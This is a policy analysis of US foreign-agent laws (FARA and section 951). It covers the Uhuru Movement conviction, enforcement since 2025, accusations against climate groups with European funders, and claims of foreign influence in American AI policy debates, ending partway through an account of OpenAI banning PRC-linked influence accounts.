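| Relationship | Acting at its order or request, or under its direction or control | Agreeing to operate under its direction or control |
| Activities | Political work, publicity, handling money, representation | Almost anything |
| Duty | Register publicly, report and label | Notify the Attorney General before acting |
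| Maximum prison term | Five years | Ten years |

Registering under FARA also satisfies the duty to notify under section 951. Section 951 is narrower than FARA because a private foundation abroad cannot trigger it. But when a foreign government is involved, section 951 is more dangerous for an advocacy group, because it has no exemption for academic work and prosecutors may not have to show that the defendant knew about the duty to notify.

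### The Uhuru case

The African People's Socialist Party, based in St. Petersburg, Florida, leads the Uhuru Movement and has campaigned since 1972 against what it considers the colonial treatment of African people. In 2015 Aleksandr Ionov, who ran the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, paid for the party's chairman, Omali Yeshitela, to visit Moscow. Ionov was working with Russia's Federal Security Service.

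Over the next seven years Ionov made many requests of the party, and it usually did what he asked. *United States v. Romain* (Pryor, 2026), the appeal ruling, describes the requests in detail. Ionov told the party to draft a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people, and wanted it "ASAP". He asked for articles about Russians in American custody, a video congratulating the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk, and public support for the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 he asked for protests against Meta, Facebook's parent company.

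The sums were small. Ionov gave the party $500 in 2015, and he sent $7,000 of the $12,000 he pledged for a four-city tour. Yeshitela guessed that Ionov had to justify the expense to someone. Yeshitela had already told party members that Ionov's organization was clearly an "instrument of Russian government" and that this "does not disturb us."

Prosecutors charged Yeshitela and two other party members, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, with acting as Russian agents without notifying the Attorney General, and with conspiring to do so. They charged Augustus Romain, who had left to found another party, only with conspiracy. In 2024 a jury acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel of acting as agents but convicted all four defendants of conspiracy. Romain got five years' probation, and the others got three years each.

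The split verdict is legal because people can conspire to commit a crime without completing it. It is still puzzling, because the government's evidence of an agreement consisted largely of things the defendants had done at Ionov's request, and they had notified nobody. Jurors do not have to explain their verdicts, so the acquittal could reflect real doubt that the defendants had acted as agents, or a compromise.

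On August 5, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the convictions. The defendants argued that the government was punishing them for political speech. Chief Judge William Pryor accepted that the case involved speech, but reasoned that section 951 applies to agents regardless of what they say or which government directs them, and that they may say anything once they have notified the Attorney General. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed.

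The defendants also said that they were Russia's allies, not its agents, and that they had held the same opinions before they met Ionov. Pryor answered that shared beliefs gave them a motive to accept Ionov's direction. The statute covers "direction or control", and he concluded that direction must be weaker than control because each word should add something. He used dictionaries to interpret "direction" as "guidance", and held that a jury could find the defendants had accepted Ionov's guidance by carrying out his plans.

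This reading worries people who run international projects, with some reason, because guidance is an ordinary part of a partnership and many groups receive it from foreign ministries or aid agencies that also fund them. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, took a more protective view. It said that to count as a foreign government's agent, a person must do more than act in parallel with that government or pursue a goal they share. The broader reading could also affect FARA, which lists "request" as well. If "direction" is weaker than "control", then "request" is presumably weaker still.

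But under the ruling, a group can still be an ally of a foreign government without being its agent. An appeals court reviewing a conviction must view the evidence as favorably as possible to the prosecution. Pryor declined to credit the defendants' version "even if it is permissible", so another jury could have believed it. The evidence was also far stronger than in Du Bois's case. Ionov made specific requests, the party repeatedly complied, he paid some of the costs and wanted reports, and Yeshitela knew that the Russian state was behind him. A group that published the same praise of Russia without being asked would not have broken this law.

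The defendants said they did not know they had to notify anyone. Pryor held that this was no defense, because earlier rulings in the same court do not require prosecutors to prove that defendants knew. The law therefore offers little protection to a small group that has no lawyer and agrees to help a foreign official.

*US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist weekly The Militant, called the decision a blow to constitutional rights. It also reported that FBI agents had raided the party's offices and its leaders' homes before dawn. It described the case as a use of FARA, although none of the defendants faced a FARA charge.

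### Enforcement since 2025

In a February 5, 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Civil enforcement was to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. The memo seemed to be good news for advocacy groups, since few of them do anything like spying. Prosecutors dropped the FARA-related charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, because of the memo.

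Prosecutors continued several other cases that had begun before the memo, with mixed results. The trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, ended in December 2025 when jurors could not agree on any count, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The government said it would retry her. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, of failing to register and of conspiracy. That fall, two weeks before jury selection was due, prosecutors agreed to defer their case against Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, FARA.us reported.

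President Trump signed the second policy document, NSPM-7, on September 25, 2025. By contrast, this national security memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence told agencies to investigate, among others, nongovernmental organizations with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks" that were violating FARA. Saul Ewing's *2025 FARA Report* (2026) explains that the memorandum brought FARA matters to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal agents and local police.

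A president cannot change the definition of an agent by memorandum, and read literally, the passage concerns only groups that break the law. But investigators have to start before they know who has broken it, and the passage suggests that they start with groups that have foreign contacts and funders. A charity that used to expect a letter from a small office of registration lawyers might now hear from counterterrorism investigators, and its donors may leave before they learn that the matter concerns registration paperwork.

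The memorandum did not quickly lead to FARA cases against the groups its supporters had in mind. In a June 2026 letter about opposition to data centers, Senator Tom Cotton complained that nobody in the network he described had faced a FARA charge (Cotton, 2026).

While the White House was asking for more enforcement, the Justice Department was having trouble publishing guidance. In October 2025 lawyers searching its website found new advisory opinions that it had posted without the usual notice. FARA.us' *DOJ Sort of Releases Six New FARA Advisory Opinions* reported that five of the six concerned section 613(d)(2), the exemption nonprofits most need. By early November there were 17, and then the department took them down. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025) suggested that the posting might have been an accident and said the opinions would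 probably remain valid.

The department announced 28 opinions in the fall of 2026. According to FARA.us, 16 of them had been part of the earlier accidental release. The other 12 went back as far as October 2024, and in half of those the department told the person or group to register. For about a year before the announcement, a charity's chance of knowing how the government interpreted the law had depended partly on whether its lawyer had saved the accidentally released pages in time.

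New regulations may remove some of this guesswork. The Justice Department proposed a large revision in January 2025 and received only 16 substantive comments. One of them, ICNL's *FARA Comment to Justice Department* (2025), accepted that the government should regulate foreign governments' intervention in American politics, but argued that FARA covers far too much ordinary cross-border work and confuses nonprofits. In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" its proposals. According to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), the rule will probably widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use and explain how to label digital material. These changes would more clearly help companies than advocacy groups. The rule still appeared to be pending at the start of December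 2026, and only Congress can remove the word "request" from the statute.

### The announcement of September 16, 2026

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued a press release reminding the public of the penalties under FARA and section 951. The release announced no charges or new rules. The department wrote that the two laws help stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents or covert funding to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings".

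The most discussed passage of the release was about protest. The department warned citizens and noncitizens that they must register if they act "as an agent of any foreign power" in any public activity, such as "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power". Those who did not register could face up to five years in prison. The department also said it "recognizes and protects the First Amendment rights" of people who express their opinions in public. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, notes that the release named nobody and did not mention AI.

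Most of this was not new law. A person who organizes a demonstration at a foreign government's request, in order to change American policy, has long had to register unless an exemption applies. But the department's choice of example matters, because it mentioned people at demonstrations instead of the lobbyists or consultants who make up much of FARA's usual business. The phrase "propaganda or other goals" is also vaguer than the statute's definition of political activities. A demonstrator who misses the words "as an agent" could conclude that it is a crime to march for something a foreign government also wants.

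The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, described the release in roughly that way. He wrote that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public had to notify the government, which leaves out the requirement of agency. He concluded that the real targets were ordinary opponents of AI and data centers, whom President Trump had accused two days earlier of a conspiracy that pleased only China. The timing makes this suspicion reasonable, but it is an inference, since the department did not say in the release whom it had in mind.

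Lawyers who work with the statute also found the release unusual. Hickey, who had left the department, discussed it on a Just Security podcast with David Aaron, another former national security lawyer there. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) calls the announcement "unusual" in its introduction. Wiley told its clients that enforcement had been fairly quiet for a year and that the release might signal an increase.

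Two indictments that followed did not involve advocacy groups. On November 18 the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges against Igor D'iu over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a technology and defense company in Silicon Valley. The charges included violating section 951, stalking and identity-document fraud. On December 1 the department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reported the indictment of a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September. Two cases are too few to establish a policy, but the first, at least, involves the kind of alleged conduct that Bondi's memo told prosecutors to focus on.

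## Climate groups with foreign funders: the closest American precedent

Since 2018, Republican officials have accused American environmental groups of violating FARA. Their campaign is the closest American precedent for AI safety organizations because it targets a policy movement that takes large sums from a few wealthy foundations, some of them abroad. No climate group appears to have faced a FARA charge as a result, but one of the largest foreign funders has stopped giving to American nonprofits.

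### The letters of 2018

The first accusations were about work in foreign countries, not foreign donors. On June 5, 2018, Republicans Rob Bishop, chairman of the House Natural Resources Committee, and Bruce Westerman, a committee member, wrote to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group with a program in China. They suspected it of aiding China's "perception management efforts" on pollution, according to Inside Climate News' *GOP Congressmen Launch ‘Foreign Agent’ Probe Over NRDC’s China Program*. They gave it about a week to provide records of any payments from Chinese officials and either prove that it had registered under FARA or explain why it didn't have to. ChinaFile's *Letter from U.S. Congress Questions U.S. NGO’s Ties to Chinese Government* (2018) quotes their complaint that NRDC "appears to practice self-censorship".

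The worry had some basis, since a group that needs Beijing's permission to work in China has a reason to hold back criticism of Beijing. But FARA requires that a group act at a foreigner's request or direction, and a group that keeps quiet to protect its own access has not done that.

NRDC replied the same day that it worked for Americans and that its goals were "manifestly in our national interest". The committee sent similar letters to three more groups that year. The Center for Biological Diversity had to account for its work with Japanese officials, according to Saving Seafood's *House lawmakers step up probe on green groups’ international work* (2018). ThinkProgress' *House Republicans intensify campaign against environmental groups with overseas operations* reported that the World Resources Institute had a week to produce a large set of documents and name every employee who had done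 any China-related work since 2014. Earthjustice received the last letter, in October. Roll Call's *House GOP Targets Natural Resources Defense Council* (2018) noted that the committee had already investigated other groups that opposed the Trump administration's environmental agenda.

The Daily Signal's *House Leaders Question Environmental Group’s Ties With China* reports that NRDC and the Center for Biological Diversity met their deadlines and that neither had registered as a foreign agent. The inquiry ended in 2019 when Democrats took over the committee, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*.

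In September 2020 Liz Cheney, then a Republican congresswoman, raised the accusation again, asking the Justice Department whether groups that opposed fracking were conduits for Russian and Chinese influence. A month later the head of the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to pass a similar complaint to the department's FARA unit. After Republicans regained the House, its Natural Resources Committee opened a second inquiry in 2023 and wrote twice to the League of Conservation Voters.

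### Five foundations and almost $2 billion

On October 31, 2025, a group called Americans for Public Trust published a study of five European foundations that give money to American nonprofits. The Federalist's *Foreign Charities Have Pumped $2 Billion Into U.S.-Based Leftist Groups* (2025) was among the conservative outlets that covered it. The group's director summarized the findings for Congress (Sutherland (2026), in *Written Testimony of Americans for Public Trust*), and a later letter from state attorneys general, on the letterhead of the Montana Department of Justice (2026), adds some details:

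| Foundation | Country | Given to US groups | Groups | A large recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | Switzerland | $750 million | 152 | ClimateWorks Foundation, $186 million |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) | Britain | $553 million | 39 | Energy Foundation China, $70 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Britain | $530 million | 41 | ClimateWorks Foundation, $147 million |
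| KR Foundation | Denmark | $36 million | Not given | Center for International Environmental Law, $1.4 million |
| Laudes Foundation | Switzerland | $20 million | 17 | Pulitzer Center, $3.7 million |

The sums are cumulative; CIFF's, for example, covers 2014 to 2023. CIFF's money comes from Christopher Hohn, a British hedge fund manager, and Oak's from Alan Parker, a British billionaire who made his fortune in retail.

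Americans for Public Trust calls this "foreign dark money", although it found all of it in the foundations' own annual reports and grant databases. The complaint still has some merit, because American charities do not have to publish their large donors' names. A voter would not learn about Oak from ClimateWorks' tax return, and would have to think of checking the Swiss foundation's website.

The $2 billion is a poor measure of foreign spending on American politics. The recipients include the Carter Center, best known for monitoring elections and fighting disease abroad, and CIFF's *Update for our partners* (2025) says CIFF mainly paid American groups for work outside the United States. Some totals also differ by source. The attorneys general put the World Resources Institute's total at $17 million, while Sutherland had told Congress two days earlier that it was $74 million.

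Americans for Public Trust describes itself as nonpartisan. *Americans for Public Trust (APT)*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate action, links the group's former outside counsel, Adam Laxalt, to the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo. These ties help explain why the group studies donors to the left, but its figures come from public records that anyone can check.

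### Energy Foundation China and the Center for Climate Integrity

On December 16, 26 State Attorneys General (2025), all Republicans, asked the Justice Department to investigate two climate groups under FARA.

Their evidence was much stronger against Energy Foundation China, an American charity that makes grants for clean energy. According to their letter, it had 80 to 90 staff in China and at most three in a shared office in San Francisco. Its president used to work at a Chinese government climate center, and according to its own website, China's state planning agency supervised its Beijing office. In 2023 it supported a trip that took six American mayors to China. The trip resembles the conference plan that led the Justice Department, in October 2024, to tell another nonprofit to register. If the planning agency had asked for the mayors' trip, Energy Foundation China would find it very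 hard to claim an exemption.

The letter does not show that the agency asked for anything of the kind. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign nonprofits with offices there to have an official supervisor, so supervision of the Beijing office does not prove control over work in America. Much of the letter's evidence about American lawsuits also dates from before 2019, when Energy Foundation China separated from the group's American operation. A former executive said the group did not fund activism, litigation or lobbying in any country, but the attorneys general answered that it had reported direct lobbying in the United States on its own tax forms, though without giving amounts. They also cite a California filing that lists $200,000 in payments to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in the spring of 2025. The request to investigate Energy Foundation China was reasonable,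 because its internal records could show who decides what it does in the United States.

The case against the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports lawsuits against oil companies, is much weaker. CIFF gave more than $7 million for the center's work between 2018 and September 2020. The attorneys general admitted they could not tell whether CIFF had paid anything since, but argued that the center was still a foreign agent because the work had continued. They also described CIFF as aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, citing its grants to Chinese state bodies and its director's seat on a Chinese advisory council. None of this shows that anyone in London or Beijing told the center to support a lawsuit.

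*Bondi is urged to probe climate groups for China ties* (Clark, 2025) quotes the center's president as saying it had "never received a single cent of foreign funding". Both sides could be technically right, because until about 2021 the center was a project of another charity, the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, which may have received the money on its behalf. A group in this kind of arrangement can sound evasive even when its denial is honest.

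### Testing the case against more than 150 groups

On February 12, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and 18 colleagues went much further. They asked for a FARA investigation of every American group in the study, more than 150 in all, on the theory that each grantee was its funder's agent. Their evidence meets some of FARA's requirements better than others:

| FARA requires | The February letter offers |
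|---|---|
| A foreign principal | Five foundations with headquarters abroad, which clearly qualify |
| An order, request, direction or control | Grant agreements, shared goals, reports to funders and site visits |
| Political work, or handling money, for the principal | Campaigns, policy research and grants to other groups |
| No exemption | One sentence saying that none seems to apply |

The letter's argument is weakest on the second requirement. It cites no agreement with a particular group and instead infers the relationship from each foundation's general policies, in Oak's case "assuming Oak followed its procedures with each grantee". Oak examines applicants' finances, visits them, signs a grant letter and often gives money for several years. Almost any careful foundation does the same, and if that created an agency relationship, the Carter Center would also be a foreign agent.

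The attorneys general had some official support for this argument. They cited the Justice Department's 2021 opinion on the peace organization whose grant came with objectives and a final report. But a foreign government funded that grant, while the five climate funders are private foundations. Their grantees may therefore qualify for the exemption in section 613(d)(2), as an American group with a grant from a foreign nonprofit did in March 2024. The February letter does not discuss that exemption. A group would have to prove that it qualified, but investigators would normally want some reason to doubt that the exemption applied before contacting 150 charities.

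Shared goals are even weaker evidence of foreign influence. The Environmental Defense Fund was founded in 1967, 16 years before Oak, the oldest of the five foundations. According to Sutherland, the five have given it about $21 million in total; its revenue in 2023 alone was nearly $250 million. It is very unlikely to have taken up environmentalism to please them. Even *New Report Exposes the Foreign Cash Behind ‘Extremist Climate Activist Movement’*, a hostile article in The Daily Signal, says that foreign funding "does not necessarily change the priorities or goals" of such groups.

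According to the letters, CIFF develops a budget and work plan with each grantee and releases money only if the group keeps to them. KR can send its own consultants to examine a project, with "unlimited access to all information". It also gave more than $300,000 to a project called Stop the Money Pipeline, partly for "Pushing Back on the Anti-ESG Movement in the USA", meaning opponents of environmental and social standards in investing. The grant could amount to a request if KR proposed that campaign and chose the group to run it, but if the group proposed it, the wording would only describe what KR had agreed to support. Emails from before the grant would probably show who proposed the campaign, but the attorneys general did not have them.

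By contrast, Americans for Public Trust (2026) lists a $10 million grant from CIFF to the Windward Fund, a fiscal sponsor, for the stated purpose of "climate change". That gave Windward hardly any direction on how to spend the money. Intermediaries like Windward and ClimateWorks are still more exposed than most groups on the list, because FARA covers people who distribute money for a foreign principal as well as those who campaign for one. But prosecutors would have to show that an intermediary was carrying out a funder's wishes rather than choosing its own grantees.

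Foreign funding of lawsuits also leaves the groups vulnerable. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development took CIFF money and agreed to pay some of the legal costs when Hoboken, New Jersey, sued oil companies. The December letter compares this to a 2024 case in which the Justice Department told a law firm to register over foreign-funded lawsuits. But in that case the foreign nonprofit had helped find the plaintiffs, and the letter does not show that CIFF had any part in choosing Hoboken.

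### The hearing and the FRONT Act

Two days before the February letter, the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, held a hearing on foreign influence in American nonprofits. Sutherland testified about the five foundations and about Hansjörg Wyss, the Swiss billionaire whose money had prompted Ohio's ballot measure law. *Six Key Moments* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, says the committee has referred eleven tax-exempt organizations to the IRS for investigation. It does not say how many, if any, work on climate.

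Democrats agreed that malign foreign influence was a problem but accused Republicans of looking for it only among progressive groups. According to The Star's *China and Trump targeted in House hearing on foreign influence*, Richard Neal of Massachusetts pointed to the $400 million aircraft President Trump had accepted from Qatar through his library foundation. Others noted that Attorney General Bondi had cut back FARA enforcement. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the committee there was "no need to be searching for dark conspiracies" when the administration was not using the tools it had. A Republican then got him to concede that his group had once taken money from Wyss's foundation.

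The Democrats had a good argument about selective attention, but it left the questions about Energy Foundation China unanswered. The most useful proposal came from Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant, who wanted nonprofits' tax returns to include questions about fiscal sponsorship. The answers could give the public new information about sponsored projects without labeling anyone a foreign agent. Dubinsky also wanted to know who was behind large contributions. If the IRS published those answers, it would raise the privacy concerns that decided *Bonta*.

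The Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency (FRONT) Act, introduced in 2025, would amend FARA. It would require certain tax-exempt groups to register if they received funds from a "foreign country of concern", according to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026). Foreign funding alone would then be enough to require registration, as in Russia's 2012 law, but only if it came from certain countries. American laws usually reserve the phrase "foreign country of concern" for countries like China, Russia and Iran, so the bill probably wouldn't cover money from any of the five European foundations. Other pending bills would narrow FARA's exemptions or require people to register retroactively. Most had made little progress by February 2026.

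### What the campaign has cost

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Justice Department had charged any of these climate groups under FARA or that any had registered because of the letters. The department declined to comment on the February letter, according to Fox News' *Trump calls for immediate investigation into officials who pushed climate change policies*. *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported that a grand jury was investigating Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups, but that is a separate matter.

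The clearest loss is the funding from CIFF, which announced on October 8, 2025, that it would redirect its money from American nonprofits to groups elsewhere. It said it was "no longer confident in our understanding of the US policy environment" and called the decision a precaution until the authorities made the rules clearer. CIFF had given American groups an average of about $55 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The decision covered almost all of the American groups it funded, including those that worked on children's health abroad as well as climate campaigners.

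Sutherland told Congress that her organization's work had "shamed" Hohn into stopping. That may be partly true. Americans for Public Trust (2025) had called for state and federal investigations of Hohn and CIFF, and National Review covered its findings on September 24. But the next day Trump signed NSPM-7, which refers to groups tied to foreign foundations, and CIFF's statement mentions neither the findings nor the memorandum. Whichever mattered more, CIFF left because it could not tell what the government might do, and it did so before the five-foundation study and both letters from the attorneys general.

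Devex's *US nonprofits hatch escape plans in case foreign funders dump them* describes how nonprofits then prepared for other foreign donors to leave. The groups that received letters in 2018 had to spend staff time collecting records, though they do not seem to have published what this cost them.

Groups on the list may also attract other investigations. West Virginia's J.B. McCuskey, who signed both of the attorneys general's letters, subpoenaed 350.org seven months after the second. 350.org had received about $9.6 million from the five foundations, but he issued the subpoena under a consumer protection law, and it may have had nothing to do with foreign money. In July 2026 a group called State Armor urged Congress to investigate the Environmental Law Institute, which runs climate science courses for judges, over alleged ties to China (Schmad 2026, *China-linked green group training US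 judges draws fresh heat*). The institute was already on the attorneys general's list because of grants from Oak.

The groups have continued their work despite the pressure. *Far-Left Dark Money Behemoth Spent $1.6M To Back Democrats’ Lawsuits* (Catenacci, 2026) reports that the New Venture Fund, another large recipient, paid $1.6 million in 2025 to a law firm that represents states and cities suing oil companies. Their accusers have continued too. *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on the Left’s Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026) reported in August that Americans for Public Trust was writing to all 50 governors about a new database of more than $5 billion in foreign grants. The group's figures have also appeared in the dispute over AI data centers.

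## Accusations of foreign influence in American AI policy, 2024 to 2026

The figures on foreign foundations first appeared in the AI debate in May 2026, in a report about opposition to data centers. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already accused the Centre for the Governance of AI of breaking FARA. The Centre is a British AI safety nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should handle the risks of advanced AI.

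### Ted Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that the Centre should register because of its political activities in the United States:

- It was co-hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body.
- It had answered the administration's requests for public comment on AI policy.
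- It had spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum.
- Its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington.
- It belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and seemed to have helped shape federal draft guidance on the misuse of AI models.

Cruz took much of his evidence from the Centre's own annual report. American officials had invited several of these contributions, but FARA's definition of political activities has no exception for advice that officials request, so this part of his argument was fairly sound.

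Cruz had more trouble identifying the foreign principal. He wrote that the Centre itself "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" because it was based in Britain and most of its directors were foreign, and then concluded that it should register as an agent. But an agent acts for somebody else, so a foreign organization is not its own agent when it speaks for itself.

Cruz could have made a better case against the Centre's American branch, which he called a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, or against the staff who lobbied in Washington. FARA covers employees, so the staff might have been agents of the British organization. The British government could also have been the principal if its institute had asked the Centre to lobby Americans. Cruz cited joint research and the conference, but he cited no such request. He wrote that no exemption applied, but he discussed only the academic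 exemption, not section 613(d)(2), which nonprofits most often need.

Much of the letter attacked European regulation. Cruz described concern about AI risk as a way to gain control over the technology and what people could say online. He gave Garland until December 12 to supply any registration records, the department's correspondence with the Centre about FARA, and its communications with the Centre and other foreign bodies under a departmental AI program. The letter did not ask Garland to open an investigation, although the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, said it did.

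ICNL tracks congressional letters about FARA. It lists no reply to this one and no investigation, but it seldom notes what happened after a letter. Garland left office two months after the letter was sent.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

In 2024 Cruz was worried about Britain and the European Union. By 2026 the accusers had turned to China. Their main source was the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on May 18. The institute is a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. Sam Lyman, its head of research, argued that foreigners were trying to slow American AI through three channels:

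| Channel | Main examples | Sums cited |
|---|---|---|
| State media | China's CGTN, China Daily and Global Times; Russia's RT | None |
| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham | Tricontinental, The People's Forum, BreakThrough News, CodePink | About $278 million to six American nonprofits, 2017 to 2023 |
| Foreign billionaires | Hansjörg Wyss's two charities; Alan Parker's Oak Foundation | More than $2 billion to American advocacy groups |

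The state media outlets published under their own names. Lyman lists a few items, such as a China Daily article blaming AI for rising American electricity bills, but gives no evidence that many Americans saw them. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR he thought Chinese state media were much keener to promote China's own data centers (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, carried by Michigan Public, 2026).

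Lyman's case is strongest on Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai and made his fortune selling a software company. The New York Times found in 2023 that he worked closely with Chinese government media and that the groups he funded shared staff and office space. Singham says he does not work at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Since Singham has settled abroad, he can be a foreign principal even though he is American. Prosecutors would therefore not need to prove that an order came from the Chinese government. They could try to show that a group did political work in the United States at Singham's own request. That is easier to prove than control by the Chinese state, but evidence that he sent the group money would not be enough on its own.

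On AI, Lyman mostly shows that these groups agree with Beijing. Tricontinental, a think tank, has criticized American restrictions on chip technology since 2021 and opened one newsletter with a quotation from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson. CodePink, an antiwar group, attacked data centers in January 2026. Lyman also thinks it significant that two outlets in the network published articles on the same day, March 27, 2026, one about China's progress in technology and the other about AI in the war on Iran. Two articles on different subjects do not show that the outlets planned their coverage together, though outlets that share staff may well do so.

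Lyman also overstates an accusation from India. Delhi's police alleged in a charge sheet that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of the network behind an Indian news site. Lyman describes this correctly at first, but he writes in his conclusion that the payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese. The charge sheet was a police accusation and contained no such finding by a judge.

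The billionaires' $2 billion is the least informative of the sums, since most of the grants had nothing to do with AI. Lyman writes that a "significant portion" now goes to organizations leading the campaign against data centers. He gives no figure for that portion, but he cites an American Energy Institute estimate that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Even if all of that came from the $2 billion, it would be about 2 percent of the total, and the groups also work on other issues. The estimate may leave some groups out, since more than 230 signed a letter calling for a national halt to new data centers.

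### A letter, a bill and 107 days

The environmental group Food & Water Watch organized that letter, sent on December 8, 2025. The following March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a federal moratorium on new data centers, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. Lyman counts 107 days between the letter and the bill, and argues that such efficiency usually points to "coordinated advocacy infrastructure" rather than spontaneous opposition.

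Lyman gives no figures for how long other bills take, so it is unclear whether 107 days is unusual. Three and a half months seems long enough to draft a bill when a coalition has already published its demands. He says the bill follows those demands closely, which suggests that the sponsors read the letter or worked with the people who wrote it. Advocacy groups routinely try to get their demands into bills, and a coalition funded entirely by Americans could have done so just as quickly. The timing is some evidence of coordination between activists and politicians, but not of foreign direction.

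The chain of money that Lyman calls the cleanest has the same weakness. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which signed the coalition letter the next year. Lyman does not show that the grant paid for work on data centers or that Wyss asked anyone to sign.

Lyman leaves open whether the three channels "formally coordinate", but he says public reporting has already met the legal threshold for registering Singham's network under FARA. He wants Congress to make policy groups disclose their foreign funding, whether or not the donor directed anything.

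Lyman disclosed in the report that he used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. Dossier's *The CCP's War on American AI*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, says he helped with the company's one-gigawatt data center in Texas and learned from the experience how "astroturfed opposition" works. Someone who has spent time trying to get a data center built may be too quick to see an organized enemy behind its opponents. That does not make his figures wrong, and most of them come from public records.

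Other accusers had money at stake. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and an investor in a huge planned data center in Utah, claimed to have found two Chinese "cells" there. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit to which he said the Chinese Communist Party was sending millions of dollars. The accusation was easy to refute because NPR checked the group's tax filings and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. The group laughed at the claim and used it in a fundraising video, but O'Leary had also named current and former employees, some of whom might reasonably have taken it more seriously.

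Foreign money is not needed to explain the opposition to data centers. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed building them in their own communities. Masley argues in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that most of the alarming claims began in American newspapers and spread because people found them shocking. He accepts that China has an interest in slowing data center construction in the United States.

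### How AI safety became part of the accusation

Most opponents of data centers object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use or the effects on their neighborhood. AI safety organizations worry about what advanced AI systems could do, regardless of where the data centers are. Some people hold both views, but a town can reject a data center without considering catastrophic risks from AI. The recipients that Lyman names in his account of foreign funding are mostly socialist, antiwar, environmental and financial reform groups, and none is mainly an AI safety organization.

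He connects the two causes through a 75-minute panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders held at the US Capitol on April 29, 2026. Two of the four speakers came from Chinese institutions. Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor to China's cabinet. Xue said the idea of an AI race between the US and China was inaccurate, and called for "safe zones" of cooperation.

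Lyman calls the panel the culmination of an influence campaign. Listeners had good reason to want to know about Xue's government role, since someone with an official post may not be free to contradict official policy. But Sanders invited the speakers to a public event, and Lyman concedes that "None of this is hidden". He offers no evidence that Beijing arranged the invitation. He also accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over safe AI, and such talks would be hard to prepare if Americans treated every conversation with a Chinese expert as part of an influence campaign.

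The association could still hurt AI safety organizations. A group that has never taken a position on data centers might host the same two speakers at a conference, and a critic could then describe it as part of a campaign that supposedly includes Singham, Wyss and Chinese state television.

### What OpenAI found

On June 10, OpenAI provided much better evidence of a covert Chinese effort. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company had banned.

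The first group's operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans on social media. They used ChatGPT to produce short comments and pictures blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the material beside links to real news stories. OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

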